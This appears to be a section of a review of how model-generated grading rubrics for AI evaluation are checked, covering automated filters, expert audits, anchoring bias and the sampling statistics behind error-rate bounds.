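Other automated methods keep a criterion if it separates good answers from bad ones. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to propose criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one in pairs from a set of about 36,600. They then trained a program to choose and weight the criteria, concentrating on the pairs that were difficult for it. After they discarded near-duplicates and criteria that contributed little, about 1,000 general criteria remained, from which the program chooses six for each new question.

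The method almost closed the gap between model-written and human rubrics on RubricBench. GPT-OSS-120B picked the preferred answer 82.8% of the time with the selected criteria, compared with 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with the human ones. However, the selected criteria and the human rubrics often led it to the right verdict on different pairs. Of the 1,147 pairs, it got 152 right only with the selected criteria and 155 only with the human rubrics.

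The method did worse on safety, where accuracy was 83.8% compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics. On the safety questions in another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the grader's accuracy fell from 83.3% with no rubric to 72.4% with the selected criteria. These results make the method less promising for medical use.

As with OpenRubrics, a false criterion can pass this kind of filter. Suppose a rubric on Scottish contract law rewards answers for giving a six-year time limit, when the limit is five years. Preferred answers are usually more thorough, so they are more likely to mention a time limit at all. If, in 100 pairs of answers, only the preferred answer says six years in 40 pairs and only the rejected answer does in 10, the criterion favours the preferred answer in 80% of the 50 pairs where it makes a difference, so the filter would keep it.

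A filter can also remove a correct and important criterion. If every answer in the collection gives the correct 4 g limit for paracetamol, the criterion that checks the limit doesn't distinguish between answers, so it looks useless. Removing it would matter only when a later model recommended 6 g and the rubric didn't catch the error.

Sun and colleagues avoid some of these problems because their criteria are general, such as sticking to the requested content. But such criteria leave the grader to check the facts, as does the generic rubric that Farrow and colleagues tested. The bank can also inherit the biases of GPT-OSS-120B, which made all the judgments used in training. The measurements that Qi and colleagues tested for RIFT are similarly limited because they can flag a criterion that seems irrelevant but not one that states a plausible falsehood.

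### What automated checks cannot certify

A reviewer can confirm that a criterion matches its source, but the source may be wrong or out of date. FinAutoRubric uses a cutoff to block sources that are too new and instructs its models not to present old information as current. Still, no fixed rule can identify every page that has been superseded. A similar system for medicine might base a criterion on the old US guideline on mammograms. The reviewer would see the same starting age in the guideline and approve the criterion, unless it also found the 2024 update.

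The models can also misread the question. In one BigFinanceBench question about the restaurant chain Chipotle, the user asks about a hypothetical increase in new store openings. FinAutoRubric's rubric applied the increase to all stores open at the end of the year. An earlier step had recorded both readings, but the reviewer checked the rubric only against the one the writer had chosen.

Lee and colleagues found the mistake by altering existing answers to break a condition in the question, such as the period or an assumption, and scoring them again. The altered answer scored lower in 41 of 50 pairs, as it should, and the same in eight. In the remaining pair, about Chipotle, it scored higher, earning 55 points for the wrong reading of the question while the original answer got zero. An arithmetic check could not have found this error, because the calculation was correct but answered the wrong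 question.

The model that writes the criteria and the model that reviews them can make the same mistakes. Suppose the writer makes 100 errors in 1,000 criteria, and the reviewer normally misses one error in five. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 20 errors remain, or 2% of the criteria. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as the writer in 50 of the 100 cases, it approves all 50 and misses 10 of the others, so 60 errors remain, or 6%. The reviewer's approval looks the same in both cases.

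Using models from different companies should make shared mistakes less likely because their training differs, but they have also learned from many of the same public documents. Requiring the reviewer to reopen the source helps more directly when both models misremember a fact. It helps less when both misread the source in the same way or choose the same accounting convention where an expert would choose another.

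On the 100-question benchmark that Lee and colleagues released with FinAutoRubric's own rubrics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (77.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (71.6%) scored highest. The same two companies made the models that wrote and reviewed the rubrics. These two top scorers may be the best models, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they might also score higher because they make the same choices as the models behind the rubrics. Lee and colleagues did not test a reviewer from the writer's own model family, so their results don't show how much a reviewer from a different family helps.

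## How do experts audit rubrics, and how do their corrections feed back?

Experts can catch mistakes that the writer model and the reviewer model share, but how many they catch depends on what they check. Some projects have experts judge every criterion, while others have them inspect a sample of each batch or the cases that look most likely to be wrong.

### Voting on every criterion

For MedDialogRubrics, the collection of criteria about what a doctor should ask a patient, Gong and colleagues gave each criterion that passed automated screening to three experts. Each expert independently voted to keep or delete it and suggested changes, such as clearer wording or a narrower scope. A criterion needed at least two votes to stay. The researchers then merged overlapping criteria and revised the rest using the experts' comments.

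More than 60,000 criteria remained at the end, so the experts must have cast more than 180,000 votes. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 1,500 hours of work. In 30 seconds, an expert can decide whether a doctor should ask about chest pain, but can't look up a guideline.

Voting works better for questions of professional judgment than for questions of fact. Suppose a criterion gives an outdated US starting age for routine mammograms. If two experts remember the old age and one knows the new one, the majority will keep the criterion. The third expert's comment might still lead to a correction, but only if whoever revises the wording takes it seriously.

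Experts who vote on a list may also overlook what isn't on it. A doctor seeing a patient with a severe headache should ask whether it came on suddenly, because that can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. If the model never proposed this criterion, the experts don't vote on it. Gong and colleagues reduce the risk with an automated check that each list covers the warning signs in the guidelines, but the check can't find an important question that the guidelines omit.

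### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Checking a sample takes much less time than checking every item. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used sampling to control the quality of training data for a Chinese medical model. The audit covered physicians' annotations of exam-style questions and the reasoning behind the answers. It did not cover rubric criteria, but a developer could audit them the same way.

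The physicians first judged whether each answer was correct and usable, then scored the reasoning on five qualities, including medical correctness and completeness. They rewrote anything that got less than full marks. If a question had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option, they discarded it and recorded the reason. The project then sampled each batch and accepted it if at least 95% of the sampled items met the standard. Otherwise, the batch had to be reworked.

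In a sample of 200, for example, at least 190 items would have to be acceptable for the batch to pass. A bad batch is more likely to pass by luck when the sample is small, and Ding and colleagues don't give their sample sizes.

Unlike correcting only the sampled items, reworking the whole batch can remove faults that the auditors never saw. But a batch with 4% faulty items will usually pass, and the faults outside the sample will remain. The rule also counts every fault equally, so a batch of 1,000 criteria could pass with 40 misspelled drug names or 40 dangerous doses. A hospital that used this rule for rubrics could also fail any batch whose sample contains even one dangerous criterion.

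The workload also raises doubts about how closely the physicians could check each question. At least two clinicians approved each of the 311,088 questions that Ding and colleagues kept, for a total of about 622,000 approvals. Split among 160 physicians over two months, that is roughly 90 approvals per person per working day. At five minutes each, those approvals would take seven and a half hours a day. Nearly half of the physicians were residents in their first or second year.

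### Auditing the cases most likely to be wrong

An audit can also concentrate on difficult or dangerous cases. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The benchmark includes 103 consultation questions with 1,726 criteria. Physicians checked the grader's decisions about whether answers met the criteria, but not the criteria themselves.

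The researchers selected 811 decisions about 48 answers. They looked for cases in which model graders disagreed, scores differed widely or the patient's safety was at stake, and added as controls some answers they expected to score very high or very low. They excluded 17 answers that were too badly cut off to judge, which left 548 decisions. The physicians agreed with the main grader, GPT-OSS-120B, on 81.4% of them.

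A broader audit covered 1,013 decisions about answers from nine models to six cases. The grader agreed with the physicians on only 70.5% of these decisions and recognised 51.8% of the criteria that the physicians considered met. Of the four graders compared, it agreed with the physicians most in the targeted audit but least in the broader one. Results from a targeted sample therefore may not hold for the rest of a collection.

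An audit of grading decisions can expose a vague criterion, because the physician and the grader may interpret it differently, but it is much less likely to expose a false one. If a criterion wrongly requires an answer to give a 6 g limit for paracetamol, and the answer does, a physician asked only whether the criterion is met must say yes.

Specialists separately reviewed the content of NPCBench, checking its guideline assumptions and standardising its drug names, doses and units. A developer could combine this kind of review with the targeted design by sending experts the criteria on which two writer models give different values and those that could harm a patient if wrong.

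### What an auditor needs

An auditor should see the full question, because a criterion can be true in general but wrong for the person asking. The question must also contain enough information to have a definite answer. Wang and colleagues excluded six treatment questions from scoring because the patient's records did not contain enough evidence for the decision.

The auditor also needs the source behind each factual criterion, and the date and jurisdiction that apply. In NPCBench, for example, one part asks models to stage a cancer under the eighth edition of the international staging rules, and another part uses the ninth edition for the same disease. An auditor who applied the wrong edition could reject a correct criterion or approve a wrong one. For some treatment questions, Wang and colleagues kept the date of the decision when they anonymised the records, so that reviewers could tell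 which edition of the guideline applied.

A fixed list of faults lets different auditors give the same problem the same name. The list could combine RIFT's nine failure modes with contradictions and types of factual error, such as outdated values. A severity scale separates a clumsy phrase from a criterion that could reward dangerous advice. NPCBench applies a simple severity scale to answers, deducting two points for a major error and one for a minor error.

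Finally, the auditor should write down their own answer before seeing the criterion. A completed record for a legal rubric might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | A business in Glasgow asks how long it has to sue a supplier for breach of contract |
| Date and jurisdiction | October 2026, Scotland |
| Auditor's own answer | Generally five years |
| Criterion | "States that the limit is six years" (+6 points) |
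| Source supplied | A guide to English contract law |
| Fault | Law of the wrong jurisdiction |
| Severity | Critical, because a client who relied on it could lose the claim |
| Correction | "States that the limit is generally five years" |

An auditor who hasn't recorded their own answer might open the guide, find "six years" and approve the criterion. Writing a full rubric for every question would take too long, but a lawyer can write "five years" in a few seconds.

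### Whether seeing a draft influences the expert

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%.

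These large effects suggest that experience gives only partial protection. The effect on rubric audits could be much smaller if auditors consult the sources, because they can look up a dose or a statute, whereas a radiologist rating an image has to rely on judgment.

There is little direct evidence on whether model drafts make specialists less careful when they audit rubrics. In *JHealthBench-L*, blinded reviewers flagged a slightly smaller share of the model drafts that specialists had accepted than of the criteria the specialists wrote themselves. If the drafts had made the specialists much less careful, reviewers should have flagged a larger share of the accepted drafts. However, the specialists wrote only 45 criteria, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Anchoring could also have influenced those 45 criteria, since the specialists had already seen the model's version.

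The results of Ding and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. Their physicians left 81% of the questions unchanged, revised 16% and removed 3%. The high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians trusted them too much. No group of physicians answered the same questions without seeing the proposed answers, so there is no way to tell from the results which explanation is right.

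The project did have a model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each question again, up to five times. The 6.4% of questions on which it never matched the answer key went to a panel of experts. This is cheaper than having an expert answer each question independently, but it can miss a wrong key because a single match is enough to pass. Suppose the key is wrong and the model has a 20% chance of choosing the same wrong option on each attempt. The chance of at least one match in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the check would miss about two thirds of such errors.

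A developer could measure anchoring by randomly dividing similar criteria between two groups of auditors. One group would see the draft straight away, and the other would write its own answer first. If the first group found faults in 3% of the criteria and the second in 6%, seeing the draft straight away might have made the first group miss half of the faults. Someone would still have to check the additional faults, since people who have committed to an answer may also reject good alternatives.

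### Criteria drift

An auditor's standards can change during the work. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks the user to grade a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed what they thought the criteria should be. The study used models that are now old, but its main finding is about how people grade.

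The same thing could happen in an audit. A doctor might at first approve criteria such as "Advises seeing a doctor". After reading several answers that give this advice without saying how soon, the doctor starts to flag such criteria as too vague. Suppose the doctor flags 2 of the first 50 criteria and 8 of the next 50. The recorded error rate is 10%, but if the two halves are equally good, the rate under the doctor's final standard is 16%. The doctor should go back and judge the first 50 again.

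Later work suggests that standards can become stable with practice. The experts who developed RIFT eventually stopped needing new categories for their list of faults, but auditors may still apply a stable list differently from one week to the next.

Studies also differ in when experts see answers. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write the RubricBench rubrics from the questions alone, while Shah and colleagues had clinicians compare several notes first. Neither study tested which approach produces better rubrics. Seeing answers can reveal unforeseen problems, but it can also lead experts to write criteria that favour the answers they liked. A sensible compromise is to revise the criteria using one set of answers, then keep them unchanged when scoring a different set.

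### From one correction to a better generator

Correcting a faulty criterion repairs one rubric. To prevent the same error elsewhere, the developer has to find out why the model made it. For the Scottish contract criterion, the process could run as follows:

1. **Classify the fault.** The auditor records that the criterion states the law of the wrong jurisdiction. "Wrong" alone would give the developer little to work with.
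2. **Find the cause.** The developer checks what the writer model received. The question mentioned Glasgow, but the search returned only English sources, and no instruction told the model to identify the jurisdiction.
3. **Search for siblings.** These are other criteria with the same cause. The developer lists every question that mentions a Scottish place, court or company, and an expert checks the legal claims in those rubrics.
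4. **Change the guidance.** New instructions tell the model to identify the jurisdiction before it searches, and to use a source from that jurisdiction for every legal rule.
5. **Regenerate the affected rubrics.** The developer keeps the old versions, so that anyone can see which rubric produced an earlier score.
6. **Regrade old answers.** An answer that correctly said five years may have lost six points. Every system's stored answers need new scores, since a comparison would be unfair if only the newest system benefited from the correction.
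7. **Draw a fresh sample.** Experts check criteria that played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

Audit records can show which causes to address first. In the *SafeMed-R1* data, physicians gave the lowest score for medical accuracy to only 0.44% of the items with complete records, compared with 5.8% for the structure of the reasoning and 5.4% for completeness. A developer with these results would gain more from instructions about structure and completeness than from another general reminder to be accurate, although a few medical errors can still matter more than many untidy explanations.

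Corrections can also come from errors in the answers being graded. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe "error-inductive" rubrics, which developers derive from patterns in past failures. If an AI system tells a patient to take 2 g of paracetamol at once, the developer can add a criterion about single doses to the rubric for that answer and to similar rubrics. This helps fill in missing criteria, which an auditor who reads only the existing ones may not notice.

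If a developer has already used the faulty rubric to train a model, regrading won't remove what the model learned from it. The developer would have to test the model on the affected subject and might have to train it again.

### An example with 10,000 criteria

Suppose a collection has 10,000 criteria, of which 400 (4%) are faulty. Experts check a random 5%, or 500 criteria, and recognise every fault they see. They should find about 20 faults, although the number could easily be 12 or 29 by chance. If the developer corrects only the 20 they found, 380 faulty criteria remain and the error rate falls from 4% to 3.8%.

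The audit is more useful if the 20 faults share causes. In this example, eight come from using the law of the wrong jurisdiction, six are penalties that describe good behaviour, and six are unrelated. Because the experts checked one criterion in 20, each fault in the sample represents about 20 in the collection. The table assumes that searching for faults with the same causes finds 90% of those remaining and none of the unrelated ones.

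| Cause | Found in the sample | Expected in the collection | Left after correcting the sample | Left after searching for siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong jurisdiction | 8 | 160 | 152 | 15 |
| Penalty for good behaviour | 6 | 120 | 114 | 11 |
| Unrelated errors | 6 | 120 | 114 | 114 |
| Total | 20 | 400 | 380 | 140 |

The searches reduce the error rate to 1.4%, compared with 3.8% after correcting the sample alone. These figures depend on the assumptions, and the estimates for each cause are rough. For example, eight faults in a sample of 500 are compatible with about 70 to 310 in the collection. A search can also return many sound criteria that experts then have to read. Still, a search for negative weights attached to words such as "avoids" takes minutes and could find most of the reversed penalties.

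Regenerating rubrics introduces new errors. In this example, 1.2% of the criteria have errors unrelated to jurisdiction. If the developer regenerates 1,000 criteria to fix the jurisdiction problem, that will remove about 12 of these unrelated errors, but the model will probably make about 12 new ones. The new guidance can also cause errors, since an instruction to cite a Scottish source for every rule might lead the model to cite one for a rule that comes from a UK statute and applies across the United Kingdom.

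The fresh sample is meant to catch such problems. If the experts rechecked the original 500 criteria after correcting the 20 faults, they would find nothing wrong, even if the developer had fixed none of the other 380. A new random sample of 500 would contain about 19 faults in that case, or about 7 if the searches had worked as in the table.

### Measured effects of expert feedback

None of the three projects described above reports the error rate of generated rubrics before and after expert corrections reached the generator. In MedDialogRubrics, the experts' comments changed the criteria they had voted on, but Gong and colleagues do not describe using those comments to revise the writer model's instructions.

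After Ding and colleagues trained a model on audited data, its score rose from 65.3 to 78.7 on their medical safety test and from 64.7 to 80.0 on their ethics test. Its average on medical exams barely changed, from 77.7% to 78.3%. These results are encouraging for the training data as a whole, but the researchers did not train a second model on the same data without the physicians' corrections. The gains could therefore have come from the additional safety and ethics questions rather than from the corrections.

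The closest evidence about rubrics comes from Lee and colleagues, who removed FinAutoRubric's bank of expert-screened criteria and found that coverage dropped modestly. That suggests reusable guidance helps, but models wrote the bank before experts screened it, so the result doesn't isolate what the experts added.

A fairly simple way to test the new guidance directly would be to generate rubrics for the same questions with the old and new versions, then mix the criteria so that auditors couldn't tell which version each came from. The questions should not have been used to revise the guidance, because the new version might fix only the examples it was based on. If auditors found 16 faults in 400 old criteria and 6 in 400 new ones, the error rate would have fallen from 4% to 1.5%. But if the two sets are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about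 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points, so the new guidance might have removed most of the faults or very few.

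## How many criteria must experts check, and what does a clean sample prove?

Faults may remain even when an audit finds none, but the result puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. A larger sample lowers that limit.

If a share p of the criteria in a large collection is faulty, a criterion drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. Two random criteria are both sound with probability (1 − p)², three with probability (1 − p)³, and so on. For a sample of n criteria:

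chance of missing every fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the criteria are faulty, an expert who checks ten at random will find no faults 60% of the time, but one who checks 59 will find none only 4.8% of the time. A clean random sample of 59 therefore puts an upper bound of 5% on the error rate at 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were 5% or more, fewer than one in 20 such audits would find no faults.

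### The rule of three

To get the upper bound for a clean sample of any size, set the chance of missing every fault to 5% and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Criteria checked, all sound | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
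| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule is familiar in medicine, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety analysis, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to use it. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers. Ruling out a 0.1% error rate in critical financial data takes 2,995 clean checks, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

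Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as much work. At two minutes per criterion, 59 checks take about two hours, 299 take ten hours and 2,995 take 100 hours.

A developer who wants several bounds at once needs still more checks. Suppose it wants to claim that its error rate is below 1% in medicine, in law and in finance. It needs a separate sample for each field, and if each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can allow each bound a third of that risk, or 1.67%. This raises the number of clean checks required in each field from 299 to 408.

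The 95% is not the chance that a collection with a clean sample is below the bound. Suppose 90 of 100 batches have a 5% error rate and the other ten have no faults. If experts check 59 criteria in each batch, all ten perfect batches will have clean samples, but so will about four of the faulty ones. About 30% of the clean samples would then come from batches with a 5% error rate. A clean sample is therefore less reassuring if the developer's earlier batches were bad.

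Clean samples are also poor at distinguishing one rare error rate from another. Kaur gives the example of a model that gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. A test with 520 prompts would find no harmful answers 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. A rubric developer would therefore learn very little from 520 clean checks about whether new instructions had halved a 0.1% error rate.

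### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Developers often describe an audit by its sampling rate, as in "experts checked 5% of the criteria". Readers can learn little about the error rate from that figure, as the table shows. In both of the table's collections, 1% of the criteria are faulty.

| | 1,000 criteria | 100,000 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria checked (5%) | 50 | 5,000 |
| Faulty criteria in the collection | 10 | 1,000 |
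| Chance that the audit finds none | 60% | Practically zero |
| Average number of faults not examined | 9.5 | 950 |
| Upper bound if the sample is clean | 5.6% | 0.06% |

The audit of the smaller collection will probably find no faults, but even if it finds none, the error rate could still be 5.6%. The audit of the larger one should find about 50 faults. In both cases, however, about 95% of the faults lie outside the sample, and estimating the error rate well does not fix them.

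Readers should convert the percentage of cases checked into a number, because a clean sample of the same percentage proves more about a large benchmark than a small one. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. It reports that senior clinicians checked a random sample of about 20% of the cases left after an earlier screening, which would be 500 in a collection of 2,500. If all 500 had been sound, at most 13 of the 2,500 cases (0.5%) could have been faulty, at 95% confidence. A clean 20% sample from a benchmark of 100 cases would allow up to 12 faulty cases (12%).

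In these two examples, the error rates differ greatly, but the numbers of faulty cases, 13 and 12, are almost the same. After a clean 5% sample, there could similarly be 56 faults among 1,000 criteria or 58 among 100,000. The sampling rate therefore matters to anyone worried about individual faults. If one criterion in a collection rewards a fatal dose, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it, however large the collection is. For a 95% chance of finding it, experts would have to check 95% of the criteria.

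### Correcting for a small collection

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ applies to independent draws from an unlimited supply of criteria. In a real audit, experts don't check the same criterion twice, so each sound criterion they set aside slightly raises the share of faulty ones among the rest. A clean sample is therefore stronger evidence than the formula suggests, especially in a small collection.

Take a collection of 200 criteria, two of them faulty. If experts check 155, they miss both faults only if both are among the 45 they leave out. The chance of that is 45/200 × 44/199, or just under 5%. In general, if D of the N criteria are faulty:

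chance of missing every fault = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … (D terms in all)

This follows the hypergeometric distribution. The next table uses it to show how many clean checks are needed to rule out a 1% error rate.

| Size of the collection | Clean checks needed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 155 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
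| Unlimited | 299 | – |

Above a few thousand criteria, the correction hardly matters. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that the simple formula is adequate if the sample is less than a tenth of the collection. Ignoring the correction is safe but wasteful. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description, notes that a bound calculated without the correction errs on the high side.

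The correction applies only to the collection that experts sampled. If a hospital checks all 200 criteria in a collection and finds no errors, the collection's error rate is zero. But those 200 criteria are only a sample of what the writer model can produce, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the model's error rate in future rubrics.

### Samples that contain faults

Most audits find at least one fault. In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method that extends the same reasoning to any number of faults. Its upper bound is the error rate at which a sample of the same size would contain this many faults or fewer only 5% of the time.

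Suppose experts check 50 criteria and find two faults. The best estimate of the error rate is 4%, but a much higher rate could have produced the same result by chance. If the true rate were 12%, a sample of 50 would contain no faults 0.2% of the time, one fault 1.1% of the time and two faults 3.8% of the time. These add up to about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 12%.

If experts find two faults in a sample of 50 criteria, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the fault rate runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two limits. If the true rate were 13.7%, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer faults about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.5%, the sample would contain two or more about 2.5% of the time.

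The formula in many introductory textbooks, which relies on the bell curve, gives −1.4% to 9.4% for the same sample. An error rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low. With no faults at all, the textbook interval runs from zero to zero, as if the experts had proved the collection perfect. Klie and colleagues strongly discourage this formula for low error rates, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for "central limit theorem", the result that justifies using the bell curve.)

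For the benchmark *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, write 16,702 criteria from advice that physicians had given online. To audit the criteria, they drew 50 cases at random and had two physicians judge whether each of the 292 criteria for those cases was accurate and relevant. The approval rates imply that one physician rejected 12 criteria and the other 26.

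| | Rejected | Share of 292 | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 12 | 4.1% | 2.1% to 7.1% |
| Second physician | 26 | 8.9% | 5.9% to 12.8% |

This count measures faults in model-written criteria more directly than the *JHealthBench-L* review, in which a model adapted criteria that physicians had already written. It doesn't show how many criteria were factually wrong, because a physician could also reject a true criterion as irrelevant. The model also worked from a physician's advice, so rubrics that a model writes from the question alone may have more faults.

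Samples of this size are common. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced new datasets, found that only 18% of the papers with human annotations reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items, and the median reported error rate was 6%. Twelve errors in a sample of 200 would match both medians and give a confidence interval of about 3% to 10%.

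### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A developer may only need to decide whether to use a batch of criteria, without estimating its error rate. Acceptance sampling, which manufacturers have used since the 1940s, provides a fixed rule for that decision. For example, experts might check 50 criteria and accept the batch if they find no more than two faults.

| Faulty criteria in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
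|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 11% |

This rule usually passes good batches and usually rejects very bad ones, but it passes about half of the batches in which 5% of the criteria are faulty. If a batch passes with two faults in 50, the error rate in the sample is 4%, but the upper bound for the whole batch is about 12%, so passing does not show that the batch's error rate is at most 4%.

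The rule also fails if the developer can keep drawing new samples, without reworking the batch, until one passes. A batch with 10% faulty criteria has an 11% chance of passing on the first sample and about a 45% chance of passing at least once in five.

A better way to design a rule is for the developer to decide first which error rate is good enough, which is unacceptable, and how often the rule may go wrong in each case, and then calculate the sample size. In one of Klie and colleagues' settings, a batch with 2% faulty items may fail at most 5% of the time, and a batch with 5% faulty items may pass at most 20% of the time. Experts must then check 278 items in a collection of 3,380 sentences and 305 in one of 24,799, only 27 more for a collection over seven times as large.

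Experts can check fewer items if they go one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on the collection of 3,380 sentences, of which 6.4% contained at least one labelling error. Under a stricter rule, meant to accept batches with 1% faulty items and reject those with 3%, a fixed sample required 585 checks, while checking one at a time took an average of 92. The saving was smaller for the larger collection, whose 2% error rate lay between the two limits, with an average of 462 checks instead of 682.

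The sample size also determines how well the acceptance rule in the *SafeMed-R1* project catches faulty batches. Ding and colleagues accepted a batch if at least 95% of the sampled items met the standard. Under this rule, a batch in which 10% of the items are faulty would pass 39% of the time with a sample of 20, but less than 1% of the time with a sample of 200.

### Criteria or whole rubrics

If 2% of criteria are faulty, the share of rubrics with at least one fault can be much higher. The questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* had a median of 12 HealthBench criteria each. If faults are independent, a rubric with 12 criteria has a 21.5% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of containing at least one. With 30 criteria per rubric, as in *ClinConsensus*, the chance would be 45%.

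A clean sample of 59 criteria is therefore weak evidence that whole rubrics are sound. Almost 5% of criteria could still be faulty, and at that rate about 46% of 12-item rubrics would contain at least one fault. To show that fewer than 5% of rubrics are faulty, experts would have to check 59 whole rubrics, or 708 criteria, and find no faults.

Whether experts should check single criteria or whole rubrics depends on the fault they are looking for. An expert can check a paracetamol dose without seeing the rest of the rubric, but has to read the whole rubric to notice a contradiction, a bad set of weights or a missing warning.

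Repeated criteria make it harder to count how many facts an expert has checked. According to Zheng and colleagues, roughly 42% of the criteria in *ClinConsensus* appear in only one case, and about 40% appear in more than 20. If a random sample includes the same criterion ten times, the expert has checked the fact it states only once. The expert may still need to look at all ten cases, since advice that suits nine patients could harm the tenth.

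### Faults that come in groups

Faults in the same rubric often share a cause. If a writer model applies English law to a Scottish contract, it may get the time limit, the court and the procedure wrong in three separate criteria. An expert learns less about the collection by checking all three than by checking three criteria from unrelated rubrics.

Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect:

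design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of criteria checked in each rubric, and r is the correlation between faults in the same rubric. If r is 0, a fault in one criterion doesn't make faults in the others more likely. If r is 1, the criteria in a rubric are either all sound or all faulty. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

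Suppose experts check all 12 criteria in each of 50 rubrics, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2, so the 600 checks are equivalent to about 188 independent ones. If all 600 criteria are sound, the upper bound is about 1.6%, instead of the 0.5% that 600 independent checks would give. If r were 1, the 600 checks would be equivalent to only 50, and the bound would be 5.8%. The developer can't estimate r from a clean sample, because it contains no faults to compare, and has to estimate it from earlier audits or choose a cautious value.

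If the same value of r held for LiveMedBench, its 292 criteria would be equivalent to about 148 independent checks, and the first physician's interval would widen from 2.1%–7.1% to roughly 1.5%–9%.

No published audit of rubrics appears to have measured r. The nearest figures come from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which studied tests in which groups of questions share a text or are translations of one another. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for these groups made the standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that, about 9.3, which implies an r of roughly 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in several languages, and 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading test. These values are based on whether models answered related questions correctly,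 not on whether related criteria were faulty, but they make 0.2 a reasonable assumption.

*VeRA* (2026), which describes a method for generating variants of mathematics problems, handles uncertainty about r by giving two upper bounds on the error rate. Experts checked 220 items and found no errors. Of these, 209 were generated variants, and variants in the same family relied on the same program for their answers. The upper bound is 1.4% if the variants count as independent and 2.0% if each of the 149 families counts only once. A rubric developer could likewise calculate one bound by counting criteria and another by counting rubrics.

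Spreading the checks over more rubrics reduces the problem but takes longer, because the expert has to read each new question. If reading a question takes four minutes and checking a criterion takes one, 600 checks in 50 rubrics take 800 minutes. In the same time, experts could check four criteria in each of 100 rubrics. With r at 0.2, the design effect then falls to 1.6, so these 400 checks are equivalent to 250 independent ones, while the original 600 are equivalent to only 188.

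### The conditions behind the numbers

All these calculations require the criteria to be drawn at random. An expert who checks the first 299 in a file may see only cardiology. Picking a rubric at random and then one criterion from it also favours some criteria when rubrics differ in length. LiveMedBench's rubrics have between 2 and 19 criteria, so a criterion in the shortest rubric is 9.5 times as likely to be chosen this way as one in the longest. The expert can avoid this by drawing from a single list of all criteria, or correct for it by giving more weight to results from longer rubrics. Choosing the criteria that look most dangerous may find more faults, but the expert could not then use these formulas to draw conclusions about the rest of the collection.

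The list must also be complete. If a developer adds 500 criteria after drawing the sample, the audit doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover any language or type of question missing from the list.

The result applies to future rubrics only if the developer also keeps the generator fixed. A new writer model, new instructions or different sources can change the error rate. Even with the same generator, new questions may be harder than the old ones. LiveMedBench adds cases every week, so the physicians' verdict on 50 earlier cases becomes less informative as the collection grows.

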